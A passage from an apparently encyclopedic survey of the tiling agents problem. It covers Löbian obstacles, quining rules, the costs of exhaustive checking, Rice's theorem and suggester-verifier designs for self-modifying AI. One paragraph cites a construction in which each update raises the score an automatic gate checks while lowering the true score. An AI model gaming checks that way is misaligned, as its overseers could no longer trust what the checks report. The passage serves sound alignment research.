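    do a if T proves that a leads to G or leaves the default in place

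Rewriting test, for replacing one's own code with program p:
    install p if T proves that p takes an action only if
    some version of the present program would take it
```

The outside test is the ordinary criterion of a proof-based agent, and it depends only on consequences. The rewriting test compares two programs, as AI_Q2 does, and ignores consequences. It doesn't require the agent to prove that T is sound. An exact copy passes at once, and so does a faster version of the same program.

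But the rewriting test applies only to the agent's own code. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that could build a copy of itself out of transistors. Building a computer is an action in the world, so the outside test applies, and the agent would have to prove in T that everything the new computer does will be safe. The new computer acts on proofs in T, so the agent faces the Löbian obstacle again. It can therefore install a program in its own memory but can't build a separate machine that runs the same program.

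Buying a new processor is harder to classify. The agent's code stays the same, so there is no new program for the rewriting test to apply to. Ordering the part and paying a technician to fit it are actions in the world, so they fall under the outside test. The agent must then prove that it will act safely once it runs on the new processor, which again means proving that its future proofs will be right. So it may rewrite its code to run twice as fast but can't buy a chip with the same effect. The designer could count the purchase as a rewrite, but would then have to decide about extra memory, a rented server and a human assistant who does part of the calculation. Yudkowsky describes the result as an arbitrary boundary, with more mathematical trust for physical processes on one side than on the other.

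The distinction between acting in the world and rewriting oneself is unclear when the agent builds a machine to rewrite it. Suppose the agent builds a robot that will open its case next week and replace its code with p. If building the robot counts as an action in the world, the agent has to reject it, even if it could have installed p directly. If it counts as a rewrite, the agent compares p with its present code and approves the robot without considering what else the robot might do before installing p.

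The rewriting test has the same flaw when the agent changes its own code. Suppose an agent that controls the gates of a dam is considering an upgrade that will take it offline for a week during a flood. The new program would do nothing that the old one wouldn't, so the upgrade passes, and the dam overflows during the installation. An agent that judged the upgrade by its consequences would wait until the water had gone down. Requiring the upgrade to pass the outside test as well would catch this problem but also bring back the Löbian obstacle.

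Yudkowsky allows that quining may get closer to a solution than approaches that avoid it. It has also been hard to find a simple game in which the objection matters. One reader of the 2013 paper wanted a toy problem that would force a player to follow the naturalistic principle, and was puzzled that such problems are so hard to devise. Fallenstein's solution to the game, which doesn't use quining, also began with separate rules for rewriting and acting, and Yudkowsky was surprised that it carried over to an agent with a single rule.

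### Whether updateless decision theory needs a special case

Wei Dai accepted that an agent should handle self-modification without a special rule, but thought that updateless decision theory (UDT) might already do so. Under UDT, as in the button example, the agent chooses one policy (an output for every possible input) for itself and all its copies. UDT1.1, the version that Wei Dai discusses, compares every possible policy and counts any program provably equivalent to the agent's own as a copy. The copy made of transistors is no longer a problem, because it follows the same policy whether it is inside the agent's case or on the next table.

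Accepting equivalent programs removes the boundary around the agent's hardware, but the agent still has a special rule for programs equivalent to its own. A successor that reasons in a new way doesn't automatically follow the agent's policy, so the agent has to evaluate it like any other part of the world.

Yudkowsky answered that UDT1.1 appears to violate the Vingean principle, because the agent settles in advance what its copies will do in every situation. To do this, an agent with a ten-bit input and a yes-or-no output already has to compare 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. Wei Dai agreed that the eventual solution would have to be less "brute force".

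Wei Dai's more promising suggestion was to give the agent a way to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical claims it can neither prove nor refute. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to look for a fast algorithm for a hard logic problem without being able to prove whether one exists. It would need to weigh the chance of success against the time and computation the search would take. An agent that can do this could perhaps also choose between successors with different proof systems, weighing the power of each system against the risk that it is inconsistent, much as a human would. The Löbian obstacle would then be another case of logical uncertainty.

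Yudkowsky couldn't see how calling a result uncertain would remove the obstacle, and asked for a concrete example. He also mentioned a possibly related limit, that no computer program can assign a probability above zero to the infinite sequence that records which programs eventually halt. Wei Dai didn't see the relevance, and asked what Löb's theorem would look like for a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of proving them. Another participant, apparently Fallenstein, recalled that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already looked for a solution in logical uncertainty without finding one. This participant expected the same self-referential problems to return in another form, and preferred to study them in proof-based agents, which were easier to understand.

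Later work partly supports Wei Dai. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents tile. The paper sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including agents based on several versions of updateless decision theory.

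## Checking every action or every line of the successor

A parent that works out everything its successor will do needs no special rule for its own code. It judges a new program by its consequences, as it would judge any other action, so it satisfies the naturalistic principle that the quining rules violate. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it has to consider every situation the successor could meet, and the number of situations grows so quickly that it can approve only very simple successors.

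### Going through the cases

Suppose that an agent wants to hand the gates of a dam over to a new program. Every hour, the program will read the water level as a number from 0 to 1,023, which takes ten bits, and then open or close the gates. The agent has the program's source code and reasons in a theory T. It could decide as follows:

```
for every possible sequence of water levels:
    run the new program on the sequence and note what it does
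    look for a proof in T that those actions are safe
    if no proof turns up in the time allowed, reject the program
approve the program
```

The parent doesn't need to know how the program makes its choices. The program might search for proofs in T, look up answers in a table or follow a rule of thumb. If it opens the gates at a level of 900, the parent proves for itself that opening them at that level is safe.

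Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because it limits only how far a parent reasoning in T can trust proofs it hasn't seen. Let φ be the sentence "opening the gates at level 900 is safe". T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" as long as T proves φ, and the parent already has that proof. After checking all n cases, the parent can combine the n proofs in T into a proof that the program acts safely whatever the readings, and it would need to trust the program's proofs in advance only if it skipped cases.

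The method works only for a finite list of cases. If the program runs forever, there are infinitely many sequences of readings, and a separate proof for each one doesn't give a proof for all of them. The same problem arises in PA with the hydra game. So the parent has to set a limit, for example by approving the program to run for t steps and then shut down.

The program may also be able to replace itself during those steps. The parent then has to check the replacement over the remaining time, along with anything the replacement might install. Exhaustive checking can approve a line of successors this way, but the parent has to do all the checking that the later successors will do before it approves the first one.

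### What the check costs

If a successor receives b bits of input at each step, it can receive any of 2ᵇ inputs. Over t steps there are 2^(bt) possible input histories. For the dam program b is 10, so each further step multiplies the work by 1,024. A parent that can check a billion histories a second needs the following times:

| Steps | Input histories | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
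| 3 | about 1 billion | 1 second |
| 4 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 5 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 6 | about 1.2 quintillion | 36 years |
| 7 | about 1.2 sextillion | 37,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would let the parent check roughly one more step. Ten bits is very little input. A black-and-white picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 1,024 bits, so the parent couldn't check even the first step of a successor with a tiny camera.

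The parent can save work if the successor has a poor memory. Two histories that leave the program in the same internal state will lead to the same behaviour afterwards, so the parent can treat them as one. A gate controller with eight bits of memory has 256 internal states. Together with the 1,024 possible readings, that makes 262,144 combinations, however long the controller runs. (The parent may also have to keep track of the river, since whether it is safe to open the gates can depend on more than the latest reading.)

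This doesn't help unless the successor is very small. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states. It suggests 2^80 as an example of a tractable number, but checking even that many states would take the parent in the table about 38 million years.

An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers can in principle be tested on all 2^L inputs of length L, because it does a fixed amount of computation and so always produces an answer. Melo and colleagues describe this as decidable but intractable. They suggest dividing the inputs into regions in which the network behaves like a linear function, and checking one region at a time. That would save a great deal of work, but a large network can also have an enormous number of regions.

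The parent also cannot safely check just a sample. If the dam program misbehaves on exactly one five-step history, a million random tests have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves a more general result. If a checker looks at a limited amount of evidence and never rejects correct evidence, it will approve every stage of some series of self-modifications even though the system violates the safety property throughout.

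### Each successor smaller than the last

At a workshop in April 2013, Yudkowsky turned the cost of checking into a bound on the successor's size. If the parent has to consider every combination of what the successor senses, what it does and what state the world is in, then:

```
                        cases the parent can consider
size of successor  ≤  ------------------------------------------
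                      sensor states × action states × world states
```

Suppose "size" means the number of the successor's internal states, and the parent can consider 2^60 cases, which would take it 36 years at a billion a second. If the successor's sensors, its actions and the state of the world take ten bits each, they have 2^30 possible combinations. Dividing 2^60 by 2^30 leaves the successor at most 2^30 internal states, or 30 bits of memory. Even if the parent has a terabyte of memory, its successor gets less than four bytes. Yudkowsky calls such a successor logarithmically smaller, since its memory in bits depends on the logarithm of the number of cases.

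A machine with 30 bits of memory and no outside help can pass through at most 2^30 states before it starts repeating itself, so 2^30 is a generous estimate of how many cases it can check. Dividing by 2^30 again leaves its successor with a single internal state, so the successor remembers nothing and always responds to a given reading in the same way. It can't check anything, and the line ends there. A parent able to check 2^90 cases would add only one more generation, and the checking would take it nearly three times the age of the universe.

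Melo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Determining what a finite computer will do requires a much bigger computer, and determining what that one will do requires a bigger one still. If each agent relies on this kind of checking to trust its successor, each successor has to be smaller than the agent before it, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make successors larger.

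### Deep Blue and the Vingean principle

IBM's programmers built a chess computer, Deep Blue, that played better than they did. In 1997, it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The programmers couldn't have checked its play in every possible game. If an opponent has about 30 legal replies at each turn, a game of 40 moves can go in roughly 10^59 ways, even if Deep Blue always plays the same move in a given position.

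According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have known its exact moves, because anyone who knew them could make the same moves and play at least as well. People who write a program that plays better than they do therefore have to give up predicting its moves, at least without the help of a machine. But as the program gets stronger, they can be more confident that it will win, even though they can say less about how.

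Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers relied instead on knowing how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and doing so effectively. Their belief was about how the program worked, so it covered positions that none of them had seen.

Under the Vingean principle, an agent that builds or modifies another shouldn't need to know its successor's exact actions in advance. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and a related rule of thumb is that an author can't write a character who is smarter than the author. Arbital restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. Exhaustive checking is adequate for noughts and crosses, because a patient child can work out the whole game and know in advance whether a given program will ever lose.

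The principle matters even for an agent that never changes its code. In Yudkowsky's example, a chess player considers whether to think for another minute. It can't know what it will think, since otherwise it wouldn't need the minute. But it has to expect its thoughts to be aimed at winning, or it would do better to move at once. MIRI criticizes expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, for failing to reflect this kind of reasoning.

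In the formal theory, the principle becomes a rule about quantifiers, the parts of a sentence that mean "for every" or "there is". The successor's actions may appear only inside them, and the same goes for what it senses and its internal state. Compare two ways for the parent to argue:

- "After readings 512 and 530 the program opens the gates, and that is safe. After readings 512 and 531 it leaves them closed, and that is safe." And so on through all the cases.
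- "For every action a, the program takes a only if it has a proof that a is safe."

The rule permits only the second kind of argument. It applies to all of the parent's reasoning, not just its conclusion, because an exhaustive check also ends with a "for every" sentence. The dam's owner can truthfully say that the program acts safely for every sequence of readings, but must prove it by checking each sequence in turn.

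A theorem by Demski and colleagues about UDT1.1, which picks one plan for all situations at once, shows how easily a tiling result can go wrong. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, the agent has another plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot can pretend to use the iron and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

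The proof takes a few lines. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, so there is no later agent whose judgement it has to trust. They add that a powerful agent would realistically have to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. They prove a similar theorem for an earlier version, UDT1.0, which considers one observation at a time. But that proof assumes the agent's separate choices fit together well, which is close to assuming that it can trust itself.

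### Reading the code for one general property

Deep Blue's programmers did inspect their program, and so does almost any agent that builds a successor with care. Whether this counts as exhaustive checking depends on what the inspector is trying to establish. Consider a successor with an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier:

```
repeat:
    action, proof = suggester(observation)
    if verifier accepts proof that action is safe:
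        carry out action
    otherwise:
        carry out fallback
```

The parent wants to know that every action except the fallback passes a proof check before the program carries it out. Only two lines of the program carry out actions, and one of them comes directly after the check. The parent has to read the verifier closely and make sure that the suggester can't overwrite it or reach the motors by another route. It doesn't have to understand the suggester, which might be a few lines long or a huge neural network. It also doesn't matter whether the successor will run for five steps or five billion.

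Inspection of this kind takes little work, and the more ambitious solutions to the tiling problem also depend on it. It is not sufficient, because the Löbian obstacle remains. Inspection is degenerate when the work it requires grows with the number of things the successor might do.

Reading through a program's text once takes time roughly proportional to its length. But working out everything the program might do requires considering its lines in combination. A program with 30 yes-or-no branches in a row has up to about a billion paths through it, though its text may fit on a page. Short programs can also be hard to judge for deeper reasons, like the one in Quirrell's game that self-destructs only if it encounters a proof of a contradiction.

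Melo and colleagues give a simple case in which one line of code replaces endless testing. An image classifier outputs a number that should be the probability that a picture shows a cat, but nothing keeps the number between 0 and 1. Adding a final step that clips the number to this range guarantees a valid probability for every picture.

They extend the idea to a program that judges each output of an AI model. The system returns the output if the judge approves it, and otherwise returns a harmless substitute that the judge is known to accept. This takes one extra calculation per output instead of 2^L tests beforehand. The system runs more slowly and sometimes gives a useless answer, and the model must always finish its computation. The hardest part is writing a judge that recognizes a bad output. Exhaustive checking has the same problem, since the parent in the dam example also needs a definition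 of "safe".

### Rice's theorem

Exhaustive checking takes too long, and inspection also has a limit that no amount of computing time removes. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply from researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, illustrates the argument with a short program:

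```
def program(input):
    program2(input)
    unsafe_function()
```

The program reaches the unsafe function only if program2 halts. Someone with a perfect safety checker could therefore substitute any program for program2 and find out whether it halts. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for all programs (the halting problem), so no perfect safety checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues had concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine. The Cambridge researchers at CSER reply that the theorem behind this conclusion is about arbitrary programs, while engineers are interested in particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, researchers have proved that a particular operating system meets its specification, and programmers can write code that is easier to verify.

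A participant in the forum discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* adds that some programming languages, such as Coq, guarantee that every program that passes the type checker will halt. The checker can guarantee this because it rejects many programs that would have halted, which programmers must then rewrite in a form it accepts.

This seems to be a good answer for a parent choosing its successor. The parent can reject any program it doesn't understand, so the only consequence of Rice's theorem is that it must reject some safe programs. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems entirely from parts with proven properties, using only combinations that preserve those properties. The combinations matter because a language model that always finishes its reply may still run forever in a loop that feeds its replies back to it. To prevent this, they propose a counter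 that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assumed that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its own thinking, in which case its safety would depend on theirs. CSER answers that engineers could build the machine not to run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary in this sense. CSER concedes that a complex system may still have consequences nobody foresaw, even if the theory of computation doesn't make them unforeseeable.

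Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a safety property that holds now will survive the system's next change to itself. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate of safety. In his view, restricting attention to finite machines doesn't help. Each finite machine can be checked in principle, but by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures, and a self-modifying system might turn into any of them.

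The reply about particular programs seems to work here too, because a parent that examines one proposed successor at a time doesn't have to deal with every possible machine. Amin describes a working interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can modify its own rules if a machine-checked proof shows that everything that worked before still gives the same result. One change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The system accepts this change but rejects one that would double every numerical result. The guarantee holds across successive changes, though it is much weaker than a guarantee of safety.

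Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 states. He sets them aside because safety is about what a system does. But a property of the text can guarantee something about the program's behaviour. The copy rule relies on this, and so does a parent that reads the code to confirm that every action must pass the verifier.

### Checking an answer one could not have found

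Verifying an answer is often much easier than finding it, so a parent may not need to be as capable as its successor to verify it, even though the bound on the successor's size and the Deep Blue example suggest that it does. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is an answer. In the extreme case of formal proofs, a computer can check a thousand-line proof almost instantly, while the number of possible texts of that length is far too large to search.

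A parent can therefore use results from a system that is better at mathematics than it is. Amin's interpreter treats proposed changes from a person, a language model or a blind search the same way, because a small trusted program checks the proof in every case. If each proof covers a single action, the parent has to check a new one every time, so the cleverer system can act no faster than the parent can check. If a proof shows that a whole program is safe, one check is enough. The parent may then approve a successor even though it could never have designed the successor or found the proof itself.

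Requiring a proof for every action works only when each proof is short enough to check. Many good decisions don't have one that short. Proving that a chess move is the best available may require checking a vast number of continuations. Deep Blue had no such proof for most of its moves, so a parent that insisted on one would have had to reject the program.

Prediction also depends on the time available. A reader of Arbital's entry objects that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out all of its calculations on paper. That is right, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At a minute per position, a person would need some 380 years to work through one second of its calculations. The reader suggests that Deep Blue may have been faster than people without being more intelligent, in which case the principle would apply to it only under a time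 limit, such as a chess clock.

A parent that isn't in a hurry can exploit the difference. Suppose it needs a minute to work out whether the gate controller with eight bits of memory responds correctly in one of its 262,144 combinations. It can check them all in about six months. Afterwards the controller may respond in a microsecond, 60 million times faster than the parent could have decided. Chess programs benefit similarly, because people have used computers to work out every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that looks up the answers plays these endings perfectly with very little computation.

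So exhaustive checking limits how many situations a parent can approve its successor for, but not how fast or how well the successor acts in them. An agent could get a very good gate controller this way, but not a better judge of successors, because every program such a judge might have to evaluate is a separate situation. There are 2^800 possible texts of just 100 bytes (800 bits), so no parent can test a new judge on all of them.

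## A program that meets the stated conditions and still copies itself

The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asks three things of a decision rule: it should tile, and it should respect both the Vingean principle (no need to predict the successor's exact actions) and the naturalistic principle (no special rule for building successors). Each of the simple rules falls short on at least one count:

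| Rule for accepting a successor | Tiling | Vingean | Naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an exact copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is equivalent to the parent, or provably no more reckless | Yes | Yes | No |
| The parent has checked every case | Only for a few, ever smaller successors | No | Yes |
| The parent can prove that it is safe | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row includes Wei Dai's AI_Q2. A comment on *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives his version for the chocolate problem. This version accepts a program if PA proves that the program always says yes to chocolate and accepts no successor that the parent would refuse.

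Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark that the Löbian obstacle arises only when all three conditions are required together. If the line of successors may end, the agent can accept whatever it can prove safe. If the agent may predict its successor, it can check every case, and if it may have a special rule for its own code, it can copy itself. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* presents a program that seems to meet all three conditions and still copies itself, even though requiring all three looks like a way to exclude both exhaustive checking and self-copying. The forum post grew out of a conversation with Wei Dai and was online by the end of June 2017.

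### An exam with a successor to name

The program plays a game with a fixed number of rounds. In each round it receives the text of another program, P, and a limit of N steps. It must output what P returns and the source code of the agent that will play the next round. The final score is the number of correct answers.

Running P takes more than N steps, but N steps are more than enough to find a proof in PA of what P returns. For example, P might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 10^30 one at a time, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion additions a second. But PA has a short proof that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, which gives the answer almost at once. The questions get harder each round, so the first agent can't answer them all in advance, and the limits are so large that a fixed amount of preliminary work makes no real difference.

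A larger program, U (for "universe"), runs the game. The agent has the full text of U, including its own code, by quining. U marks each answer in three steps:

1. It runs P to the end, however long that takes, and compares the result with the agent's answer.
2. It checks whether a search of far fewer than N steps would find a PA proof of what P returns, but ignores the answer in the proof.
3. It awards the point if the agent was right or if there was no such proof.

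The last step gives the agent the point for any question that has no easily found proof, so unfair questions don't count against it. The second step ignores the answer in the proof because, if U treated that answer as correct, an agent could get full marks by finding the same proof, even if PA were wrong. U runs P instead, so the agent scores only if what PA proves is true. To expect a good score from a successor that relies on PA, an agent has to believe that PA's answers are right, and an agent that itself reasons in PA can't justify that belief.

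The post also requires the agent to use the same logic to answer the question and to design its successor. The agent must also reproduce itself each round, instead of just building a special-purpose successor that answers with PA and copies itself.

### How the program gets full marks

The solution consists of an outer program, A, and an inner program, B, which A finds by searching:

```
A, when it receives a question:
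    leave the question aside for now
    for a small number of steps, search for programs B
        such that PA + Con(PA) proves:
            "if every instance of A hands over to B,
             U will end with a score of s", for some number s
    hand the question over to the B with the highest s

B, when it receives program P and limit N:
    for slightly fewer than N steps, search for a proof in PA
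        that P returns some particular value
    answer with the value from the first such proof
    name A as the successor
```

Con(PA) is the statement that PA is consistent. PA can't prove this about itself, so PA + Con(PA) is a slightly stronger theory. In it, A can prove that B gets full marks:

1. A chooses B before it looks at the question. Every instance of A therefore does the same calculation and chooses the same B.
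2. B always names A, so A plays every round and hands every question over to B.
3. In each round, either U gives the point away or B finds a proof in PA that P returns some value v.
4. If PA is consistent, P really does return v.

Only the last line needs the extra axiom. Suppose that P returned a different value, w. Its run is finite, so PA could prove step by step that P returns w. PA would then prove that P returns both v and w, which is a contradiction. The step-by-step proof may be too long to write down, as it would be for the sum up to 10^30, but A only has to know that it exists.

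A uses a stronger theory than B, much as a parent uses a stronger theory than its child in the shrinking chain of theories. That chain eventually runs out of theories, but here B hands over to A, which uses the stronger theory again in the next round. B couldn't prove that A's theory is consistent, but it doesn't have to, because it names A without evaluating it. The last line of B serves the same purpose as the copier's test for identical text.

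### Checking the three conditions

A tiles, meaning it reproduces itself, only if it has the right rule for breaking ties. The highest possible score is the number of rounds, and a version of B that names itself as successor would also reach it, so A has no reason to prefer the version that names A. The post doesn't treat this as a strong objection, and it does seem easy to fix.

A also has no special rule for successors. It judges B's answers and B's choice of successor together, by the score that U will award. This is an advantage over AI_Q2, which ignores consequences when it compares programs. B still handles the two tasks differently, since it searches for a proof to answer the question but names its successor automatically. However, A chose that automatic step for its effect on the score.

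The Vingean principle is the one condition A may not meet. A can't answer the later questions in advance, and it proves only that whatever value B finds will be right. But A does decide in advance which B to run, and each later instance makes this decision again with the same result. The author calls that an implementation detail, which nobody would object to without knowing how A works inside.

Demski and colleagues object that UDT1.1 leaves no later agent to trust, and this objection seems to apply to A as well. They think it makes no difference whether the agent saves the result of its calculation or repeats the calculation at each decision. A does not know what mathematical answers its successors will reach, but it knows exactly how they will choose their own successors, which was supposed to be the difficult part of trusting them.

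### The missing rule against "meta-quining"

A's method extends beyond mathematics questions. The author expects it to handle every tiling problem that quining can solve, as well as the usual tests for updateless decision theory, such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize alone. If the predictor works by running a copy of A, then A's assumption that every instance hands over to the same B also covers that copy, so A picks a B that leaves the smaller prize alone. The author says an optimist could call A a version of updateless decision theory that solves the tiling problem.

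The author does not share that optimism. A seems to be quining in a roundabout way, and the author suspects that people who work on tiling agents wouldn't accept it, but can't say which principle would rule it out. The author suggests a "no meta-quining principle" without defining it, and asks whether humans would obey it, since someone who works out the right decision theory in the abstract and then always follows it behaves rather like A.

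It is hard to see what the definition would be. A rule that made A consider the question before choosing B would achieve little, because A could consider it and still choose the same B. A rule against choosing the same B every time would exclude too much, including an agent that reconsiders in each round and keeps finding that its present methods are best. The problem with A seems to be that its successors couldn't reach a different conclusion whatever they learned, but in this game they have nothing to learn that would justify one.

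### Using the stronger theory only where it is predictable

One commenter describes a more general principle behind the trick. An agent should do a small amount of very predictable reasoning in a strong theory (PA plus the assumption that PA is sound) and do everything else in PA. When it reasons about a similar agent, it can simulate what that agent does in the strong theory and trust whatever the agent then does in PA. An agent could rely on its own old results in the same way, by re-running only the short part done in the strong theory and accepting the rest.

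The commenter assumes soundness where A assumes only consistency, because soundness is more flexible. Consistency is enough in the game because P always finishes. But a consistent theory can prove false statements about whether a program finishes. For example, if PA is consistent, so is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. That theory proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed, even though no contradiction exists. If the questions were about whether P ever finishes, A would need to assume more than consistency.

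On this principle, an agent could change its code and still trust the result, as long as the new version used the strong theory only in ways the old one could simulate. The commenter notes that this may seriously limit self-improvement. A successor needs the strong theory to choose its own successor, so it must make that choice in a way its parent can predict. It could become much better at mathematics, or at anything else it does in PA, but not at judging new agents, which is also a limit of exhaustive checking.

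Every agent might also have to simulate every other agent's use of the strong theory, and the work could grow out of control. The commenter is cautiously optimistic about this, because an agent can simulate another that assumes PA is sound without making that assumption itself. The simulations can therefore run in plain PA, and only the decision to run them needs the stronger theory.

### Asking for real improvement

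A participant in the discussion then noticed that, besides exact copies of itself, A would approve a version with some inefficiency removed, as long as the change provably didn't affect the choice of B. This doesn't help much, because A might as well delete all its code for choosing B and appoint a B that copies itself. The participant therefore asked for a version of the problem that requires nontrivial self-improvement, but gave no formal definition. Another suggestion was to start with an informal account of what people want from self-modification and turn it into a toy problem that A can't solve.

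The exam can't be that problem, because B gets full marks from the first round and no successor could do better. A harder exam might include later questions that B is too slow to answer, but that an agent could answer using a faster method it discovered during the exam. B would fail this exam, but A might still pass, because it could look for an inner program that spends part of each round searching for faster methods. If A found such a program with a suitable proof, it would again settle on a fixed program in the first round.

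Nobody seems to have supplied the missing definition since. Demski and Garrabrant describe a harder version of the tiling problem, in which an AI must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself and still trustworthy, but they state it only in words. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an overview page last edited in 2024, still describes an agent that creates "similar or slightly better versions of itself", which includes an agent that makes exact copies. The theorems of Demski and colleagues are about stability and don't require any improvement.

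Progress has been slow partly because hardly anyone works on the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) knew of no other earlier tiling researcher still working on it. In the discussion there, Demski reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

Moser and colleagues do define improvement, though for an automatic gate that checks updates and not for a rule that has to approve itself. Each program has a score, and an update counts as a strict improvement only if it scores higher than the present program, so an exact copy always fails. But if the score has a maximum, a sequence of strict improvements has to end. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it halts on the input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, so there can be only one improvement. Allowing equal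 scores would let the sequence continue, but exact copies would then pass too.

They also consider an easier task than the gate's, in which a search procedure receives a list of proposals and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Like a perfect gate, such a procedure is impossible in general. Their proof uses a list in which the first program behaves badly if the procedure picks it and well if it doesn't, while every other entry is a copy of the present program. The procedure therefore either picks a bad program or misses the only improvement.

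The guarantee returns if the designer limits both the number of proposals and how long each one runs. The procedure can then simulate them all and pick one that scores higher within the limit. So a designer who excludes copying by definition and still wants this guarantee has to go back to exhaustive checking. Even then, the guarantee covers only the score within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true score. For instance, if the gate checked only the first hour of each program's run, each update could do a little better in that hour and worse from then on.

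In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor instead aims to accept a broad range of successors, whether or not they are better. Like the earlier design, his program for the chocolate problem accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor is good, but he changes the definition of "good". A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors. The new program can show that it meets this definition because it accepts a successor only when it has such a proof.

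Payor wonders whether this is only another kind of quining. A commenter thought so at first, because a circular definition like this can have many solutions, and the program might trust only programs that used the same one. The commenter withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent. Payor's program also accepts the earlier design and everything that design accepted, so it is much less restrictive than the copier. But it rejects a program that accepts successors after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists. To approve that program, it would have to prove that whenever its theory proves such a proof exists, the proof does exist, and by Löb's theorem it can't prove this in general.

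## Approving a successor for what its design guarantees

With the suggester-verifier design of Fallenstein and Soares, a parent can rely on the general fact that its successor takes no action except its fallback without a proof check. The parent doesn't have to compare the successor's text with its own or work through everything the successor might do.

### A minimum standard for every action

The fallback policy can be as modest as doing nothing, which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. For any other action, the suggester has to supply a proof, in a theory T, of the target theorem:

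expected utility of the suggested action ≥ expected utility of the fallback action

The agent never has to calculate either expected utility, which might require a complete forecast of the world. It needs only a definition of expected utility that the suggester can prove things about. A proof that opening a dam's gates slightly is no worse than leaving them shut might use some facts about the water level but none about next year's weather.

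If everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well in expectation as it would by always following the fallback policy. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel described the aim for advanced AI as "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial, while the verifier and fallback policy are meant to keep it from being destructive.

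The same reasoning can justify a successor whose theory the parent can prove sound. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) simplifies the other conditions. The parent has to prove that the successor judges actions by the parent's utility function, and that installing it would be at least as good as the parent's fallback even if the successor only followed its own fallback policy.

The last condition must allow for a failed installation. Soares mentions cosmic rays, unexpected breakdowns and other agents trying to control the same machine. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The successor's fallback is worth 0.65, installation works 99% of the time, and a failed installation is worth 0.20. Installing the successor is then worth at least 0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.6455, so the parent can approve it. If installation failed one time in five, this minimum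 would be 0.56, and this argument would no longer justify the change.

### Why the suggester can change freely

None of the conditions concerns the quality of the successor's suggester, because a suggestion has no effect until the verifier accepts its proof. The parent can therefore approve a successor with a far better suggester without having to trust that suggester. In the example, the parent knows that the successor is worth at least 0.6455. With a good suggester, its true value might be 0.95, but the parent doesn't need to know that to approve it.

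The copy rule would reject the new suggester because its text is different. Exhaustive checking would require the parent to find out what the new suggester proposes in every situation, which is hopeless if the suggester is much more capable than the parent. The suggester-verifier design lets the parent accept a better suggester, the part of the agent where most of its intelligence lies. The parent can also accept a better fallback policy, or a faster verifier if it can prove that the new one accepts only valid proofs.

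A better fallback makes the guarantee stronger but leaves the suggester less freedom. In chess, if the fallback is to resign, every legal move is provably at least as good, so a terrible suggester could lose every game without violating the guarantee. If the fallback is to play the move chosen by a strong chess program, the guarantee is much stronger, but few other moves will have a short proof that they are at least as good, so the suggester can rarely improve on the program's choice.

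The design also doesn't force the agent to improve, since a successor with the same suggester meets the conditions as easily as one with a better one. But unlike the copy rule, the design doesn't penalize the better successor for being different.

### Seven rewrites and no more

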